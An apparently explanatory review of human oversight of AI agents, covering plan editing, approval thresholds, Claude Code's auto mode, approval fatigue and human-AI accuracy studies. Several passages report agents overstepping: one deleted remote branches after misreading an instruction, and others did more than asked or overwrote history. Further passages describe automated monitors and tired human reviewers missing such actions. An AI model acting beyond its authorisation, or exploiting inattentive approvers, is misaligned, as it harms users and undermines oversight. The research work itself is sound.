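*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses editable plans for an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Each plan is a list of instructions in ordinary language. A plan written as a program would be more flexible, but fewer users could read it. The agent waits for approval of the plan from the user, who can later pause the agent or take over its browser.

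The researchers tested the agent on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. It completed 30.3 per cent alone and 51.9 per cent when it could consult a simulated user, though it asked for help in only a tenth of the tasks. The simulated user was another language model that had extra information about each task, including a plan written by a person, and it supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of cases. The result shows that an agent can benefit greatly from a user who knows how to do the task, but it is generous to assume that most users do. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a current one would leave less room for improvement.

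In one study, twelve people used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Seven of them edited the agent's plans before it started, mostly to add their own preferences. Five complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. Four wanted to return to a finished step, change it and rerun the task from there.

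*DesignerlyLoop* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lets designers edit the model's reasoning. One designer interviewed beforehand had complained of being unable to revise just one premise partway through, and of having to keep all of the model's reasoning or start again. The system has two canvases. The designer arranges goals and constraints as linked notes on the first, and double-clicking a note opens the second, where the model lays out a chain of reasoning steps. The designer can rename, reorder, delete or regenerate these steps without changing the goals.

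Twenty professional designers used DesignerlyLoop and a diagram editor with the same model. The researchers report significantly better and more creative designs with DesignerlyLoop. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of editing, because DesignerlyLoop could pass linked notes to the model as context, while the diagram editor passed only the selected note. The steps on the canvas are model-generated text and may not match the computation behind the model's answer. Editing them still has an effect, because the edited text becomes part of the next prompt.

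### The arithmetic of errors

Dividing a task creates places to catch mistakes. Suppose the lease agent needs ten steps, each step comes out right 95 per cent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the letter. If the errors are independent, the chance of a good letter is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. With a check after every step, it becomes:

chance that every step ends up right = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

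Here e is the error rate of a step, c is the share of errors that the check catches and fixes, and n is the number of steps. If the tenant catches and fixes 80 per cent of the errors, the remaining error rate falls from 5 per cent per step to 1, and about 90 per cent of letters come out right. If she catches only 15 per cent, about 65 per cent of letters come out right, which is five percentage points more than with no checks, and she has to stop ten times to get that gain. Finding out which catch rate is closer to that of real approvers requires measurement.

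People sometimes "correct" things that were right, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the tenant also spoils one correct step in a hundred. With the 80 per cent catch rate, success drops from 90 per cent to 82. With the 15 per cent rate, it drops to 59, slightly worse than leaving the agent alone.

More checks are not always better than one. If the tenant could catch and fix 80 per cent of faulty letters by reading only the finished version, 92 per cent of all letters would be right after that single check. Ten small checks make sense when errors are easier to see or fix in the separate parts. For example, the tenant would easily notice the four-bedroom houses in a list of comparable properties, but the letter might mention only an average rent.

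The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. An agent that has mistaken the city will probably get the rents, the local rules and the letter wrong too. In the extreme case, where all ten steps are either right or wrong together, 95 per cent of letters would be right with no checks, and one check that caught 80 per cent of the failures would raise this to 99 per cent. The tenant's oversights aren't independent either. If she doesn't know that the law limits deposits, she will miss an error about the limit wherever it appears, so checking ten times will help little more than checking once. She may also be less attentive at the tenth check than at the first.

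Early errors can also spread through a chain. Participants making flashcards with AI Chains removed topics unrelated to travel, such as education, before the model could write sentences about them. Some agents recover from errors without help. Magentic-UI, for example, draws up a new plan when it detects that a step has failed. The 60 per cent figure shows how small error rates add up, but because some agents can recover, it does not predict how often a particular agent will succeed.

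### Where splitting goes wrong

Some tasks have no natural list of steps. A few Cocoa users preferred to plan one step at a time when brainstorming, because they couldn't know what to do next until they had seen the last result. People appreciated a full plan for literature reviews, which are more predictable. Even a sensible plan can become outdated halfway through. If a user makes a major change to one step, Cocoa replaces the steps after it, but some participants wanted to keep the old steps because the outputs were still useful.

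Parts that are fine separately can also fail to fit together. Suppose the lease program summarises each clause in a separate run. It correctly reports that clause 4 lets the tenant leave with two months' notice, and that clause 19 sets a minimum term of a year. A tenant who reads and approves only the summary of clause 4 may still plan to move out before the year is up. The presentation review has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues ran the model separately on each problem so that suggestions for one would not influence those for another. That adds variety, but the colleague could receive three pieces of good advice that together don't fit into a ten-minute talk. The step that combines them might flag the conflict or leave it in, so somebody still has to read the combined result.

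Four of the twenty users were unsure how changing one entry would affect the final result, and nine found chains more complex and harder to learn than the text box. Three preferred the text box for trying out random ideas.

As agents improve, a person who checks every step spends more time finding each mistake. When steps are 95 per cent reliable, the tenant reads an average of twenty for every mistake, and at 99.5 per cent she reads two hundred. One Magentic-UI participant said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose", and several wanted to run tasks in the background. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent that requests approval for each new step may reduce its user to rubber-stamping.

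### Choosing the cut points

Errors are rarely spread evenly, so a person can check fewer steps without losing much accuracy. Suppose eight of the agent's ten steps are 99 per cent reliable and the other two only 80 per cent. Without checks, about 59 per cent of letters come out right, much as before. If the tenant checks just the two weak steps and catches 80 per cent of their errors, 85 per cent come out right. Checking all ten steps raises this to 91 per cent. The two checks therefore provide most of the benefit, as long as the designer knows which steps are weak.

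Besides concerns about accuracy, an agent has reason to stop when people want different things and it can't work out which. This is why users of Magentic-UI edited so many plans, and why one wanted an agent recommending restaurants to ask about budget and whether the user was vegan. In the lease task, the agent would need to ask the tenant which clauses to contest. It could collect comparable rents mostly without asking about preferences, although the tenant may have views on which neighbourhoods count.

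A stop is also more useful where the person can recognise a mistake. Researchers can spot irrelevant papers in a list, and Cocoa's users deleted about two of the thirteen items that an average step produced. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that one participant lived outside Washington state. A resident would notice that assumption if it were a line in the plan, but would have trouble detecting it from a single figure for the family's savings. People may not act on a problem even when they notice it. Another participant saw that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website and said "I'm just gonna trust it".

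An agent should stop for approval before taking actions that are hard to undo, even when it is usually right. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action by whether it can be reversed. The agent may scroll a page freely but needs approval to upload a file. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a separate model judges each case. Six of the twelve participants thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments. The risk of wasted work can also be a reason to stop. One Cocoa user checked the early steps closely because correcting them later would mean rerunning everything that followed.

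The step that is hardest to reverse may differ from the step where a mistake is easiest to see. A payment is hard to reverse, but the payment screen may show only a total, not the mistaken assumption behind it. The designer can add an earlier pause for review where the assumption is visible, or show the assumption beside the button that confirms the payment. Similarly, a tenant about to sign a lease could see a list of what changed since the draft she read, with the original wording of each clause.

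The number of stops should also depend on the user. Feng and colleagues suggest many controls for experts who want to keep practising their skills, and fewer for people working in an unfamiliar field they don't want to learn. Fewer controls would spare the tenant much tedium. But people in an unfamiliar field are also the least likely to spot an error, so their few stops have to involve something they can judge, such as whether they plan to leave before the year is up.

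## When should the system stop and ask?

A designer can fix some stops in advance, such as one before every payment. Others depend on the system's estimate of how likely the user is to want its next action. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) offers a rule for these cases. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step.

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, used the rule in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped her schedule meetings. Suppose a colleague writes to suggest lunch on Thursday. LookOut could open the calendar and draft an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing and leave her to click its icon. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability p that she wanted an appointment. LookOut then chose the option with the highest expected utility:

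expected utility = p × (value if she wants the appointment) + (1 − p) × (value if she doesn't)

### Two thresholds

Horvitz states the rule in symbols, and LookOut's users could set their own values. The numbers below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| | She wants the appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Doing nothing is worth 0.4 even when she wants the appointment, because she can still make it by hand. Asking costs her a moment either way. Putting these values into the formula gives each option's expected utility:

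act = p

ask = 0.8 + 0.05p

do nothing = 1 − 0.6p

Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.65p exceeds 0.2, or when p is above about 0.31. Acting is better than asking when 0.95p exceeds 0.8, or when p is above about 0.84. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.31, ask when it is between 0.31 and 0.84, and act when it is above 0.84. If LookOut couldn't ask, it should switch from doing nothing to acting at 0.625.

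The system should ask when p is in the middle range, because an answer improves the expected result most there. At p = 0.95, even a perfectly reliable answer would add only 0.05, while asking would subtract about 0.15. At p = 0.625, the answer would add 0.375 and asking would subtract about 0.17.

Now suppose the user is finishing a report, and being interrupted lowers both values in the "ask" row by a further 0.1. The range of probabilities in which the program should ask shrinks to between 0.46 and 0.74. If the values fall by about 0.21 instead, the range disappears and the program should never ask. A calendar that pops up unwanted is also more annoying when she is busy, and Horvitz points out that this raises the probability needed for acting.

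LookOut also tried to offer help at a good moment. Horvitz had found that people spent more time on longer messages before opening the calendar, so the program waited longer before offering help with them. If the user ignored its question, the program withdrew it after a while. When it couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week, following Horvitz's principle that when a program is uncertain, it should prefer "doing less" and doing it correctly.

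The program should ask over a wider range of p when a mistaken action would do more harm. An unwanted appointment takes seconds to delete, but an unwanted action that wipes a shared database might have a value of −20 on the same scale. The program should then ask unless p is above about 0.993.

### What happens when a system asks constantly

By that reasoning, an agent that runs commands on someone's computer should ask very often. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company wanted an alternative because users accepted 93 per cent of the requests and could develop "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But some requests deserved attention. In one case from the company's incident log, an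 agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, from a remote server.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users' approval rate for individual requests had reached 97 per cent, but that they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 97 per cent of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share, and Anthropic accepts that most were probably routine. The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a user can reject a plan when she simply wants something else, which takes no skill at spotting danger. But the comparison does suggest that people engage more when asked about their own aims.

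Anthropic had better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The company's automated check, a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

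The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, but the testers would have added very little because they blocked only 6 commands that the check allowed.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as fatigue, which may be right, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers missed the command even when it came early.

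The worked example assumes that the user answers correctly, and these results undermine that assumption. Suppose she refuses only a share r of unwanted actions, and the rest go ahead as if the program had never asked. The value of asking about an unwanted action then falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × r. With the values in the table, asking is worthwhile only if r exceeds about 31 per cent, so at 13.6 per cent it isn't the best choice for any value of p. That threshold is for unwanted lunch appointments and shouldn't be applied to coding agents, where the unwanted action may be a dangerous command. Still, the value of asking clearly depends on who is answering and what state they are in.

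There are good reasons to be careful with Anthropic's figures. The company was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose. They may have assumed that nothing bad could happen there, which was true because approving the planted prompt never ran anything dangerous. A developer responsible for her employer's database might read such prompts more closely.

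Anthropic's field data come only from sessions that its safety systems had flagged, in accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, and those who approved manually may have been doing different work. The figures also don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions.

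Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approval rates for each of three agents rose by about nine percentage points over time. Improvement in a single agent can't explain all three increases, although the three agents may have improved together.

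*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains, so even a fully rested reviewer would struggle to judge it.

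### Stopping at the plan or at each step

People can also fail when they have few decisions to make and better ways to intervene. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve or correct each action as it came up, and others could do both or neither.

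The four groups completed between 47 and 56 per cent of the tasks correctly, with no significant difference between them. But involvement helped with some tasks and hurt with others.

In the currency task, the agent had to buy euros and then sell dollars, but its plan put both transactions into one step. The system could carry out only one action per step, so the task failed for everyone who couldn't edit the plan. Only 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it succeeded. In the alarm task, the plan was correct. People who couldn't edit it got the right result 89 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 75 to 82 per cent for those who could.

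The plan for the Japan trip was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people check its actions raised the success rate from about 5 per cent to about 22 per cent. He et al. conclude that involving people during execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning.

They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome, and counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. For the three tasks that began with a correct plan, 75 to 97 per cent of answers were calibrated across tasks and groups. For the three that began with a flawed plan, the range was 3 to 27 per cent, because most participants trusted whatever plan they had. Editing the plan did not make them better at judging it, but made them less confident and the work more demanding. He and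 colleagues suspect that the plans misled people because they were tidy and covered most of what the task required.

This is a reason not to read too much into the 39 per cent of plans that Claude Code's users rejected, since people who reject many plans may not be rejecting the faulty ones. The agent in this study ran on GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, in a simulated environment. The system also had its own rule that each step contain only one action, and people who broke it while editing could spoil a plan that another agent would have carried out. They could not go back to the plan once execution had begun, even if it was by then obvious that a step was missing.

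### Can better design rescue oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues, also writing in August 2026, argue that human oversight of agents fails because developers have designed it badly. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, then asks for a yes or no. To answer well, the user has to remember what the agent has done, work out what the next step will change and judge whether that serves her goal, and the prompt doesn't help her do any of this. She usually sees the agent's proposal before she has formed her own view, which makes her more likely to agree. Over time, Mitchell and colleagues add, she may also lose the skills she needs to judge such proposals.

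They also worry that developers may treat each approval as a sign of success and train on it. Tired reviewers would then be shaping the next version of the system they are meant to control, and their approvals may teach it to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

Some proposals would make the user think before she approves an agent's decision. She might record her own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what assumption her approval rests on. At a consequential step, the agent could offer several options, so that agreeing would take a little thought. Other proposals would require less of her attention. The agent could finish a whole unit of work and present all its changes together, and software could first check anything that needs no judgement.

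They also want organisations to test their overseers. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic's vendor did, and give reviewers who miss one a break or more training. It could watch for people who approve work faster and faster without rejecting more of it. It could also split long sessions among several people, stop rewarding volume alone, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit personally when work is approved.

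Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They respond to the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Their article is a position paper, and they call for others to design and evaluate the measures they list. They haven't shown that these measures together would raise a catch rate like the one in Anthropic's experiment.

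Anthropic compared its automated check with ordinary permission prompts. It didn't test how well people would do with a prompt that explained a command's effects or appeared only five times a day. But even a large improvement on 13.6 per cent could fall well short of 89 per cent.

The two sides partly agree, since Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgement. Anthropic's check also judges whether the user has authorised an action, and this is where it has most trouble. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, the user might have said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the check took this as permission to overwrite the project's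 history. Anthropic concedes that handing approvals to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Teaching models to ask

An agent might also waste less of its user's attention if it asked better questions. Simply instructing a model to ask more doesn't achieve this. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) included such a model in a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over", and on average people took longer with it than with the same model without that instruction.

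Wu, Galley and colleagues trace the problem to training that rewards each reply separately. A clarifying question looks like a poor reply because it doesn't complete the task, even if it leads to a much better result three messages later. CollabLLM is trained on the later result. For each candidate reply, another model plays the user and continues the conversation for a turn or two. The system then scores the whole exchange:

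score = success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

Training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. In the study, participants were 17.6 per cent more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model and spent 10.4 per cent less time. They rated their own documents, so higher satisfaction doesn't establish that the writing was better.

CollabLLM still asked some unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the original model, but it answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent.

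Later work has concentrated on which questions are worth asking. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a user who requests a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. They define the value of a question as the improvement the assistant can expect in the final result once it has the answer:

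value of a question = expected value of the best result after the answer − expected value of the best result now

To train a model to ask better questions, researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed some of the details and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. With the same number of questions, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the missing details and the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent. Without asking questions, neither recovered much more than 14 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from better questions.

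In a follow-up study, 76 people each tried to get an image that matched a reference picture. The trained assistant produced closer matches with fewer questions and in less time. But the participants decided when to stop answering, so the study didn't test whether the assistant would stop asking at the right time. In the simulations, trained models that could end the questioning usually did so too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details.

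The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes CLARITI, a small model trained to ask programmers questions that affect the task and are specific enough to answer. It matched GPT-5 with 41 per cent fewer questions. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that training on simulated users can also go wrong, with agents acting without confirmation afterwards.

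Asking selectively can work better than asking about everything, even when the simulated user never tires. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, which applies Horvitz's calculation to language models. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean and estimates how well the task would go if it asked first or acted at once. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking and answering. On a set of cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent while asking about five times as many, and a model that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR.

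Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, generally asked fewer questions when they had more time to think. They seemed to use the extra time to improve their answers without checking whether they had understood the request. So a more capable model won't necessarily be better at asking when it should. All of these REVOIR results come from simulated users.

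### Fewer stops

Designers can also reduce how often an agent needs to ask by replacing many small requests with a few larger decisions, such as approving a plan or reviewing a finished batch of changes. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 106 studies and advise designers to minimize non-urgent interruptions because users tolerate them poorly. But a larger decision has more places where a person could miss an error. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, participants had only one plan to approve per task, and most still trusted the flawed plans.

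Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). In Baum and Laux's terms, they seem to have exchanged a gate for a switch. This lets them choose which moments deserve their attention, if they are watching and can recognize trouble.

A user can also set boundaries before the work starts. She can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can't reach her other files or the internet, or write rules about what it may do without asking. She decides once, with time to think, and the decision applies equally to every command. The drawback is that a sandbox needs a new setting for each new capability.

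People under pressure also write loose permission rules. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking them, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic now ignores the broadest rules while its automated check is running. It has also specified that the check should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To allow one of these actions, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command herself.

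Even tight boundaries can fail to capture what the user wants. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. For example, a tenant might give her AI lease agent access to her email so that it can find old messages from the landlord. If the agent also replies to one of them, it has done something she didn't ask for, using only the access she gave it.

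Anthropic combines boundaries with limited requests for user input. The agent can read files freely and edit those inside the project, while the automated check examines riskier actions. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and turns to the user. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent, so these interruptions should be rare enough for people to take them seriously.

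Making mistakes easy to undo lowers the threshold for acting in Horvitz's calculation. In the calendar example, an unwanted appointment had a value of 0. If the user can remove it with one click, its value might be 0.7, and the program should act once p passes 0.40 instead of 0.84. If undoing is so easy that an unwanted appointment is no worse than an unwanted question, the program never needs to ask. It should act when p is above 0.25 and otherwise do nothing.

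Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of this by letting a simulated user correct an answer after receiving it. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods asked more. The same reasoning explains why Anthropic lets its agent edit project files without a check, because programmers usually keep earlier versions and can restore them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be reversed, which would at least help a hurried user decide which ones to read.

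But undo can't recall a payment or a leaked password, and it depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected their coding agents' work, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they tended to miss the defects as on tasks where they tended to find them, and someone who believes the work is fine has no reason to undo it.

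## Does a person in the loop make the result better?

In his essay for Stanford HAI, Wang argues that a hybrid system can do no worse than full automation because the user is free to defer to the machine. This assumes that users know when to defer.

Suppose the lease program labels each clause as standard or unusual, and the tenant can overrule any label. Let a be the share of labels the program gets right, f the fraction of those right labels that she overturns, and c the fraction of the wrong ones that she repairs. Then:

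accuracy with the tenant = a − f × a + c × (1 − a)

Her involvement helps only if c × (1 − a) is greater than f × a.

If a program labels 90 per cent of clauses correctly, and a tenant overturns 5 per cent of the right labels and repairs 30 per cent of the wrong ones, her changes lower accuracy to 88.5 per cent. In 1,000 clauses, she would repair 30 of the program's 100 mistakes but overturn 45 of its 900 correct labels. She can tell right labels from wrong ones to some degree, since she is six times as likely to change a wrong one, but there are nine times as many right labels as wrong ones.

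The same tenant would raise the accuracy of a program that was right 70 per cent of the time to 75.5 per cent. To improve a program that was right 99 per cent of the time, the share of wrong labels she corrected would have to be more than 99 times the share of right labels she overturned. If she overturned one right label in 90, she would lower the program's accuracy even if she corrected every wrong one.

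Both f and c will probably change as a program improves. People may overrule a reliable program less often, which would help, but they may also check it less carefully, and the remaining mistakes may be in cases that people also find hard. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers refused only about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that the automated check had let through, well below their overall rate. The lower figure is the relevant value of c for measuring what people add to an automated system.

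### Experiments up to 2023

Experiments can show whether people meet this condition. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. These yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), with a small correction for sample size.

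People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On the measures the experiments used, letting the stronger of the two work alone would have been better on average.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and participant pool. The AI was 73 per cent accurate in both. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, while people classifying photographs of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with it.

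By the formula, the people judging hotel reviews must have overturned at least 5.5 per cent of the AI's right answers to bring accuracy down from 73 per cent to 69, and more if they corrected any wrong ones. The people judging birds must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes to raise accuracy from 73 per cent to 90.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, and Malone repeats this explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. It is plausible, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it. The people classifying birds may instead have made different mistakes from the AI, which would have made its errors easier for them to see.

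The type of task mattered too. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When they created something, such as text or a picture, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work often mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can take over. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

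In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The meta-analysis is therefore mainly a test of AI advice, and it provides less evidence about Wang's slider or the Wekinator. It also includes only tasks that a person and an AI can each do alone, which would rule out playing most of the instruments people have built with the Wekinator.

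These experiments also mostly predate current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, leaving no clear effect in either direction.

### Results with generative AI

So far they haven't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Leaving out the experiments with outlying results reduces that gap to 0.20.

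The agents may have misread some studies, though a second agent using another company's model checked the numbers taken from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. A bigger limitation is that the analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the models people now use. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular tool.

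Combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This lends some support to Wang's advice to break tasks up. But Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and studies with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways.

Several trials in medicine have directly compared people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. In one that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent for the physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so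 the physicians who had access to the model gained little of its advantage.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes later trials with better results for physicians. In a second trial by Goh's group, on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Neither trial showed that a physician with AI was better than AI alone.

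Many studies still leave out the AI's score on its own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes 46 dermatology physicians who answered questions, saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

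The formula also works with the roles reversed, with CORA reviewing the physicians' work. CORA led the physicians to correct 51 per cent of their wrong answers and to change 4.4 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. Because the physicians started with many mistakes, this was a large improvement. This result measures what the AI added to the physicians' work, but a hospital deciding whether to keep a physician in the process also needs to know what she adds to the AI's.

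A person can add very little when the model is nearly always right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a model that was 97.7 per cent accurate. Pathologists had more than twice the odds of a correct diagnosis when they used the model. But they kept a correct diagnosis despite a wrong prediction in only 22 of about 5,260 readings, or 0.4 per cent. Rejecting one correct prediction in every 240 readings would cancel out that benefit.

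### Why accurate advice did not help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined in more detail how experts use an AI's advice. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw only the image for some readings. For others, they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, and it had no access to the history. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

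The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, so they weren't ignoring it. Yet their accuracy didn't improve on average.

The radiologists did know things that the AI didn't. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal reader could do by combining a radiologist's estimate with the AI's. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85 and the ideal combination scored 0.88, a small improvement.

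Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's estimate made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain. The drop in accuracy is odd, because an uncertain estimate contains little information and the radiologists could have ignored it.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they behaved as though it was entirely new. In fact it overlapped with their own evidence, because they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Only the second mistake can explain the harm by itself, since a radiologist who adjusts too little toward new evidence still ends up better informed than before.

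Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on a patient's scan and puts the probability at 30 per cent. An AI also estimates 30 per cent, based on the same shadow. Its estimate adds no new information about the patient, so she should stay at 30 per cent.

If she treats it as independent evidence, she will reason that the AI has also raised the probability from 10 per cent to 30, and she will add its increase to her own. In statistics, the usual way to do this is with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Fully independent evidence would take her to about 62 per cent. The rule that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour was more cautious:

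new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × change in log-odds suggested by the AI

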